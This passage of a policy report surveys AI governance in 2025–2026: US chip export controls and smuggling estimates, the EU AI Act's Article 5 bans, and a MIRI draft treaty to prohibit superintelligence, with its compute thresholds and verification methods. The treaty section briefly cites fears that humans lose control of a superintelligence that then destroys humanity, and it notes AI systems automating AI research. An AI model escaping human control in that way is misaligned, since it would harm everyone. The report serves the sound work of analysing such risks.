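| May 2025 | The new administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Sales of the H20 could resume | Looser |
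| January 2026 | Officials could approve sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Large-scale remote use by Chinese companies needed a licence | Tighter |

Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists the conditions attached to the January 2026 change: proof that enough chips remained for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers.

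Repeated rule changes also left gaps. After officials dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia needed a licence. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report on whether such subsidiaries had used this opening to buy Nvidia's best chips. On 31 May 2026 the bureau said the licence requirement had applied to such subsidiaries since 2023 (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

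China has more leverage than the Soviet Union ever had over CoCom's members, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced worldwide export controls on them. The next month the United States suspended a rule for one year that had extended its trade blacklists to the listed companies' affiliates, and China suspended its new controls in exchange (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one-year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*).

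### Smuggling

CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS (2025)). *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, measures computing power instead of counting chips. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2022, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

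Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first method started from indictments and press investigations of chips that went missing outside China, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, giving about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each seemed to handle, giving about 700,000. The similarity of the results is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

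A few large schemes account for most known cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server company, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Smaller purchases appear in public records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of larger contracts with obscure companies.

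The rewards for smuggling are high. Epoch AI notes that restricted chips can resell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and selling them there is legal. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by November 2026. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, which is below the one-in-three chance needed to deter cheating in the first section's starting example. The high prices also show that the controls are working to some extent, since buyers wouldn't pay them if the chips were easy to get.

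Enforcement has also competed with other aims. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports the Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

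### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting computing power in another country and sending its work over the internet, which American rules mostly allowed until November 2026. The Chinese magazine *Caijing* (2026) reports that many Chinese companies came to train their models abroad and run them at home, where weaker chips are often good enough. ServerNews (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of a million H100s abroad in 2026, and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

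The practice drew attention in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said Moonshot had trained it on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around the controls. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bureau was mapping such rentals by August.

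The new rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Operators that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule blocks the largest training runs but leaves room for ordinary business use. The rule counts linked data centres together, so companies can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among them.

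The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. The United States is using its control of the chips to impose conditions on these countries, which have not joined a coalition against China. It used aid in much the same way to influence Western Europe in the early 1950s.

BIS (2026) announced the measure as a rule on "super intelligence" chips. The US government has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general since September 2026, and the rule covers chips used in ordinary AI systems, not specifically those for AI that surpasses humans at everything.

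### A wide gap in chips and a narrow one in models

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much electricity the computers inside could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were there. They put the data centre's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

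Comparing two sites could mislead if China spread its chips more widely, but national figures also show a large gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, and its newest chip is about one-seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye therefore estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's.

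Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 with the first publicly available closed model to have matched its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open-weight model, also Chinese, was at least half a year behind. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the true gap between the two countries is probably wider.

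Smuggled and rented chips explain part of the difference between the two gaps. Chinese companies can also learn from published research and from American models. They can train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this on a large scale with a model from the American company Anthropic. This is the borrowing in Gan's formula from the first section, and the leader can try to cut it off.

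*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) argues that this is now happening, because in November the American government and AI companies acted against smuggling, rentals and distillation at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot has also looked for Nvidia capacity in Europe, mainly to run its models. The American rule applies there as well.

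These figures don't measure how far behind China would be without the controls. It might be level with the United States or ahead, because it has plenty of engineers and electricity and its companies would have bought many more chips. The controls have probably set China's best models back by months. They have had a larger effect on how many people and businesses China can serve, because every user of a model takes up computing power.

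### Do controls speed up substitution?

Critics argue that the controls will be self-defeating. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to use Huawei's, which are weaker and need different software. If the United States withholds Nvidia's chips, Huawei gains customers, money and experience, and the chokepoint eventually disappears. Some evidence supports this. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 AI chips in 2024, and Somala and Bye estimate that it will make 1.5 million in 2026. Parekh cites a New York Times article from November 2026 that describes Huawei, which President Trump tried to cripple in his first term, as now central to China's AI push.

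The reply is that China can't replace the chips without replacing the machines that make them, and the controls cover both. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, bigger groups of connected chips and, from 2030, stacked layers of circuits. Somala and Bye expect these methods to bring large improvements but to leave Huawei about four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, because Nvidia is improving too. Memory may be a further obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall from less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% in 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

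China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. In 2014 it set up a large state fund to build one. When the United States let H20 sales resume in 2025, the Chinese government restricted the imports. Selling more chips might therefore have slowed Huawei less than the critics suppose.

The reply is convincing for the next few years, which may matter most if AI keeps advancing at its present speed. It is weaker over a decade or more, because chipmaking, though difficult, involves nothing a large country can't eventually work out. The substitution argument also applies more to controls on finished chips, which create a market for Huawei, than to controls on lithography machines, which make it harder for Huawei to supply that market. The equipment controls depend heavily on the Netherlands and Japan, and ABC News reports that some American senators want to compel both to match American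 limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

### Two American models withdrawn in June 2026

The United States has also used export controls against one of its own AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare, a national security law publication, described the episode that October in an article on what it called a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. An executive order that same month had asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their best models and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

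American export law lets officials act suddenly because it covers software and technology as well as goods, and because they can impose a licence requirement on a single company without new legislation. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment took effect almost a year after the American rules of October 2022. The United States needed no ally's agreement and no inspectors to act against Anthropic, since the company ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch off access.

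Acting this quickly made the policy less predictable. Companies can't plan to avoid an order if they don't know what will trigger one, and a government can remove a model in June, then bring it back in July without having to explain why. An order also works only if the company still controls every copy of the model. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, so an order to Amazon could not now recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

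## The European Union's ban on certain AI practices

The European Union has banned certain uses of AI outright, whereas export controls only limit who can get AI chips and models. The bans are in Article 5 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, and they apply in all 27 member states.

### What Article 5 prohibits

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine prohibited practices. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the ninth since 2 December 2026. Each ban in Article 5 of the law leaves out some related uses, though other laws may restrict them.

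| Banned | Not banned by Article 5 |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Ordinary persuasion and advertising |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm | Harmless services designed for these groups |
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Credit scores based on relevant financial records |
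| Predicting crimes from a person's profile or personality alone | Helping people assess facts linked to a crime |
| Untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases | Collecting images of particular people |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and uses in other settings |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired sets of images |
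| Real-time face recognition by police in public places | Authorised searches for certain victims, suspects and threats |
| Making intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | General image generators with adequate safeguards |

The law also has broad exclusions, shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act doesn't cover research and development before a system goes on sale, or systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. An intelligence service could therefore scan a crowd for faces, and an army could use emotion recognition on prisoners, without breaking Article 5.

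Foreign companies have to comply if they sell an AI system in the EU or if people use its output there. For example, an American company could not rate the moods of workers in a French factory, even if it ran the software in Texas.

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. The first section's inequality shows why this difference matters. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion would gain €5 million by monitoring its workers' emotions. It would risk a fine of up to €700 million, so even a 1% chance of paying the maximum would outweigh the gain. But suppose a small company makes fake nude pictures and earns €2 million in profit on a turnover of €5 million. Its maximum fine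 is €350,000, so it would still profit even if it were certain to pay. To stop it, regulators would have to force its product off the market, or prosecutors would have to bring criminal charges.

### How the ban on police face recognition shrank

In January 2020 a leaked draft of a Commission policy paper raised the possibility of a three-to-five-year moratorium on face recognition in public places. The Commission dropped the idea before publishing the paper. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have banned only real-time recognition by police, with exceptions for serious cases. The EU's data protection authorities then called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in public, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban real-time recognition in public places without exceptions.

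Most national governments wanted police to have face recognition for cases such as terrorism and kidnapping. In the final deal that December, Parliament accepted exceptions that narrowed its version of the face recognition ban, but kept most of the other bans it had added. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the list of prohibited practices grew from four in the Commission's original proposal to eight in the final Act.

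Police can now use real-time recognition for three purposes: to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and to locate suspects in serious crimes. These crimes must be on a list of 16 types, such as murder and armed robbery, and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Under Article 5, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, police who want to scan faces at a railway station to find a kidnapped child can do so only if their country has passed a law allowing such searches. They must first assess the system's effect on people's rights and register it in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must then approve the search and limit its time, place and target. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused,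 they must stop and delete everything they collected. They must also notify two regulators of each use.

These are serious safeguards, but they make the rule closer to a licensing system than a ban. The cameras still have to scan everyone who passes to find one person. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out that the Act forbids the use of these systems but not their sale. Police can also search recorded footage, a practice the Act regulates as "high-risk" but does not ban.

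In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Attendance was a minor offence, not one of the serious crimes listed in the Act, and campaigners argued that the law violated Article 5. Part of the dispute was whether comparing photographs soon after a march counts as "real-time" identification or as a search of recorded images. The Budapest march went ahead in June with record crowds, and police did not pursue people for attending.

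No regulator could have fined the Hungarian police at the time, because the Act's penalties did not apply until that August. Each member state also decides to what extent regulators can fine its public authorities. Article 5 will therefore probably constrain a company more than a government that wants to break it.

### Enforcement so far

National regulators enforce most of the bans. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, for systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The office therefore oversees most of the leading chatbots.

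The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives the AI Office strong powers over these systems, and international arms inspectors rarely have comparable ones. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and demand access to the AI system, with help from local police if the company resists. A company that refuses to cooperate can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

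The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Many member states were also late in setting up their national regulators. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, 18 months after the first bans took effect.

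No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the rules faced their first enforcement test over incidents at AI laboratories. That test did not concern a banned use such as social scoring.

The lack of fines could mean that companies are complying or that regulators aren't finding violations. Some banned practices are easy to hide. A worker may not know that software is rating her mood during video calls, and someone denied a benefit may not know that a score affected the decision. The bans haven't been in force long enough for courts to settle what they mean.

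For now, companies rely on the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which give examples of what is and isn't allowed. For instance, Article 5 bans a call centre from using software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers'. The guidelines came out two days after the first bans took effect and were not available in all the EU's official languages until 29 July 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that they are non-binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

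### A new ban and delays elsewhere

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to simplify the AI Act (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The proposal included no new prohibition. Around the New Year, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, made sexualised pictures of real women and children on a huge scale. Parliament and the member states then added a ban on AI systems that make such material. Parliament passed the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*).

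The new rule bars companies from selling a system intended to make the forbidden material. It also bars them from selling a system that foreseeably makes the material without significant technical modification, unless the system has adequate safeguards, such as filters and training to refuse requests for it. Companies must also correct misuse that people report. The rule extends beyond intended purpose because a ban based only on purpose, like the Biological Weapons Convention's, would have missed general image generators, whose makers don't intend them for abuse.

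The Act doesn't apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so making a fake nude picture of a classmate at home would be a matter for criminal law. The bans cover open-source systems, but a regulator can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The rules for most such uses will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The official reason was that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The delay also covers the rules on police searches of recorded footage.

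The EU postponed the rules that would have cost many companies money and added to its list of bans, which cost most companies very little.

### Why the EU can do this

The EU can pass a law on its internal market without unanimous support. The law needs a majority in Parliament and the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. It then binds even the governments that voted against it. If a government ignores the law, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. However, Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from some of the rules on policing.

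A member state also can't withdraw from only the AI Act. It would have to leave the EU, as Britain did, and give up its automatic access to the single market. By contrast, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states could leave the landmine treaty on six months' notice and lose little besides some goodwill. A ban is far more durable when leaving it also means losing something members value much more.

The EU has leverage over foreign companies because most large ones would rather drop a feature than lose access to its market of about 450 million people. It has little leverage over a company that doesn't need European customers. Clearview AI, an American company, sells police a face search engine built from billions of pictures it took from the internet. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it a total of more than €90 million under privacy law between 2022 and 2024. In response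 to the Dutch fine, Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU, and it isn't known to have paid any of the fines. The AI Act's ban on scraping also may not apply to Clearview, because whether the Act applies generally depends on where companies sell a system or where people use its output, not on whose faces are in the database.

The EU also banned uses that were easy to give up. Few European companies depended on social scoring or emotion recognition, and governments kept the military and police uses they cared about most. As Downs and colleagues would predict, the members mostly promised what they were already willing to do. The EU has shown that a group of states can ban AI applications by law, but not that they can ban an application their companies or armies badly want.

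A looser alliance could copy the EU's use of market access by agreeing to keep out products that break a common rule, much as the main buyers of synthetic DNA could insist on screening. But each government would decide how strictly to enforce the rule, and no court could overrule its decision. Companies could move to the most lenient member, and a new government could withdraw from the alliance.

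A looser group of governments than the EU may agree to much weaker rules. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, attracted more countries than the AI Act covers by requiring much less of them. Its signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada. The convention itself bans no AI practice, but its parties must assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They can exempt activities that protect national security, and they have considerable freedom in how they apply the convention to private companies. The parties will report to one another, but no court will hear complaints or impose fines under the convention.

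### Do EU rules spread abroad?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because making a single version of a product is cheaper, and other governments may copy the rules into their own laws. The EU's 2016 privacy law is the usual example, because many countries have since passed similar laws.

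There is some evidence that Article 5 has influenced lawmaking outside the EU. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that lists banned AI uses, including social scoring by public authorities. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 forbids government agencies to use AI for social scoring. However, lawmakers in both places could have objected to the same practices independently of the EU.

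Other governments have borrowed the EU's approach without its bans. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, much as the EU does for high-risk systems, but has no equivalent of Article 5. Companies can also withhold products from the EU while releasing them elsewhere, as Meta did with some of its AI models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation.

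The effect is probably weaker for banned AI uses than it was for privacy. A privacy law can affect how a company stores and handles all its data, and running a different system for each region is expensive. A company may only need to change some settings to turn off emotion recognition for European customers, and it can keep selling the feature elsewhere.

China has similar prohibitions. Rules from 2022 forbid companies to use recommendation algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, which overlaps with the EU's ban on harmful manipulation. Since June 2025, China has also banned face recognition equipment in hotel rooms, public bathrooms and changing rooms, and companies generally can't make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work.

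These rules mainly restrict businesses. Chinese police use face recognition widely, and Chinese law allows cameras in public places for public security. The EU does limit police use, but negotiating those limits took years, and they still have three exceptions. The EU and China would therefore find it much easier to agree on commercial uses of AI than on police uses.

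## A proposed ban on superintelligence and how it would be checked

The EU bans certain uses of AI but sets no limit on how capable a model may be. A ban on superintelligence would instead stop companies and governments from building more capable models, but still allow most uses of existing ones.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. A poll released with the statement found that 64% of American adults opposed developing superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo (Fortune, 2025). The statement did not explain how a ban would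 work. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any concrete version "would not feel nice to sign", as the blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

### What the draft would prohibit

A month later Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a concrete version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is a draft treaty of 15 articles with commentary. The authors fear that people would lose control of a superintelligence and that it would then cause human extinction, a risk they say many experts put at around 10%. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

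The main limit applies to training, the process that creates a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its answers. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the draft bases its thresholds on that number.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance approval, inspectors on site and only listed methods |
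| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medicine |
| Above 10²³, to modify a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

These thresholds are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The ban is partial because people could keep using all of these models, and research on specific applications such as drug discovery could continue.

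The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Unlike the purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention, this rule depends on a quantity that inspectors might be able to measure.

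To support the training limit, the agreement would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Members would also have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. Violators, including non-members, would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their data centres. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. North Korea faced no such condition when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

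### What 16 chips can do

The training and cluster limits make sense only together. Suppose each of 16 chips performs an effective 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is realistic for an H100. The cluster then performs 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and reaching the monitored threshold takes

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds, or about 7 days.

Reaching 10²⁴ takes 100 times as long, or about two years. Larger clusters are proportionally faster.

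| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The cluster limit would therefore slow prohibited training enough to give other governments two years to notice it, compared with less than two weeks if someone used a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips. It wouldn't stop anyone from secretly training a model that should have been monitored. It also gives weaker protection against changes to existing models, because 16 chips could pass the 10²³ threshold for those in about 72 days.

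Someone could also try to link several small clusters over the internet. Twenty groups of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in 36 days if they worked together without losing efficiency. The draft counts linked chips as one cluster and restricts research on training across many sites, but inspectors would still have to find the link.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after four years, 16 chips could train a model equivalent to one that takes 10²⁴ operations today in nine days instead of two years. To preserve the two-year delay, governments would have to cut the cluster limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, so they would soon be monitoring home computers.

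Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The draft lets the head of its technical body tighten the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Tightening the thresholds can't keep up with progress indefinitely, so the draft would also restrict research.

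### Checking the limits step by step

Governments would begin by finding the chips that already exist. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the chips alone draw about 70 megawatts, so the site needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so governments would have to find small clusters through sales records, police work and informants. Some of the chips would be ones smuggled into China. The draft's main text gives members 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but under a timetable in its appendix, the search for the smallest ones would last into the second year.

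Tracking new chips is easier because few companies can make them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory through packaging and sale to its installation in a declared facility, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to train a model across many scattered sites.

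Inspectors would then need to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, but a group of chips answering users' questions mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group only a slow connection to the outside, fast enough for text but too slow for large-scale training.

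Another method resembles an audit. The data centre keeps a log of its work, and inspectors rerun a sample on computers both sides trust and check that the logged jobs account for the chips' total capacity. The inspectors would have to account for nearly all the work. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, and 4% of that would be enough for a prohibited training run.

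A government that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the request being approved. But approval would require consensus on the agreement's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries use their own intelligence services.

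Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal violations that inspecting computers would miss. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier AI. American and Chinese officials could interview them and keep track of where they work. Members would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Someone who believed that a secret project could kill everyone would have a strong reason to report it. But a large workforce doesn't guarantee an early leak, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

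### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking compliance, based on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. The six are largely independent, so a violator who defeated one could still be caught by another.

| Method | How it works | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity | Unsolved security problems, and some old chips may need replacing |
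| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Could fit existing chips but needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical measurements with the declared work | Could fit existing chips but needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Nearly ready, but depends on staff loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready, but depends on how well people lie |
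| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | In use, but hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in verification, but that a determined government could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which is a much easier problem than the one the draft poses. Their findings therefore give little evidence about whether anyone could find 17 chips in a basement.

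Inspectors can substitute for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, but they say most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. To ban large training runs now, a government would have to accept foreign inspectors in its most sensitive data centres.

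How good verification has to be depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If every government agreed, each would expect to lose by cheating, and the ban would need little enforcement. But a government might expect to control a superintelligence and use it to dominate its rivals. With the first section's penalties of 20 and 10, no inspections could deter a government that valued this dominance at more than 30.

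### Objections to the draft

Research may be impossible to police, because ideas have no physical form and a small team can test them on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues reply that governments could begin by regulating funding and publication, and that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They cite as precedents the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research and American restrictions on cryptography, though the second is less encouraging because strong encryption spread abroad anyway. They concede that a few people working on an unusual approach would be hard to detect.

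AI systems that do research make this objection stronger. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing models were probably too weak to contribute much to creating superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) report in *How to govern self-improving AI* that Anthropic's models now write more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software and lead 26% of its AI research and development. If that continues, inspectors will also have to check what existing models are working on. Scher and colleagues warned that this would be more invasive and might be impossible.

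Critics can also call the 10²⁴ threshold arbitrary, since a model just above it is hardly more dangerous than one just below. According to the proposal, limiting capabilities directly would be better, but nobody can measure them before training, whereas operations can be counted. Arms control has used arbitrary limits before, as in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Such a limit can still work if both sides can detect violations. Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because each year they allow the same number of operations to produce a more capable model, while a kiloton remains a fixed amount of explosive energy.

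The ban would also sacrifice much of what people hope to gain from AI. Scher and colleagues accept that it would forgo useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. Existing models and specialised systems would remain, but every future general-purpose model above the threshold would be lost or delayed, perhaps for decades. Whether that is worthwhile depends almost entirely on how likely a catastrophe is. The case for a ban is strong at their figure of 10% but would be very weak at one in a million.

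A government that tracks chips, interviews scientists and decides which research is legal could abuse those powers. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The draft's answer is that having no agreement would be worse, because control over superintelligence might then rest with between one and ten people. That answer works only for readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone else would be accepting the certain drawbacks of surveillance to prevent a speculative danger.

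Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thinks it is too early to regulate superintelligence. He compares it to urgently demanding ways to make transoceanic jets safe in 1925, before anyone had invented the turbojet. Engineers eventually made jets very safe, but they had to build them first.

The comparison has become less apt because AI now helps to design its successors, which aircraft in 1925 did not. Engineers could also learn from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people, whereas the authors fear an accident that nobody survives. They add that a ban has to start before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards governments would have to control everyone who could run it. But LeCun could be right that superintelligence will need a design nobody has thought of. That design might take much less computation than current methods, in which case a ban based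 on counting operations would not cover it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer another alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of it automating AI research. However, they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they point to a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects the world. They therefore favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

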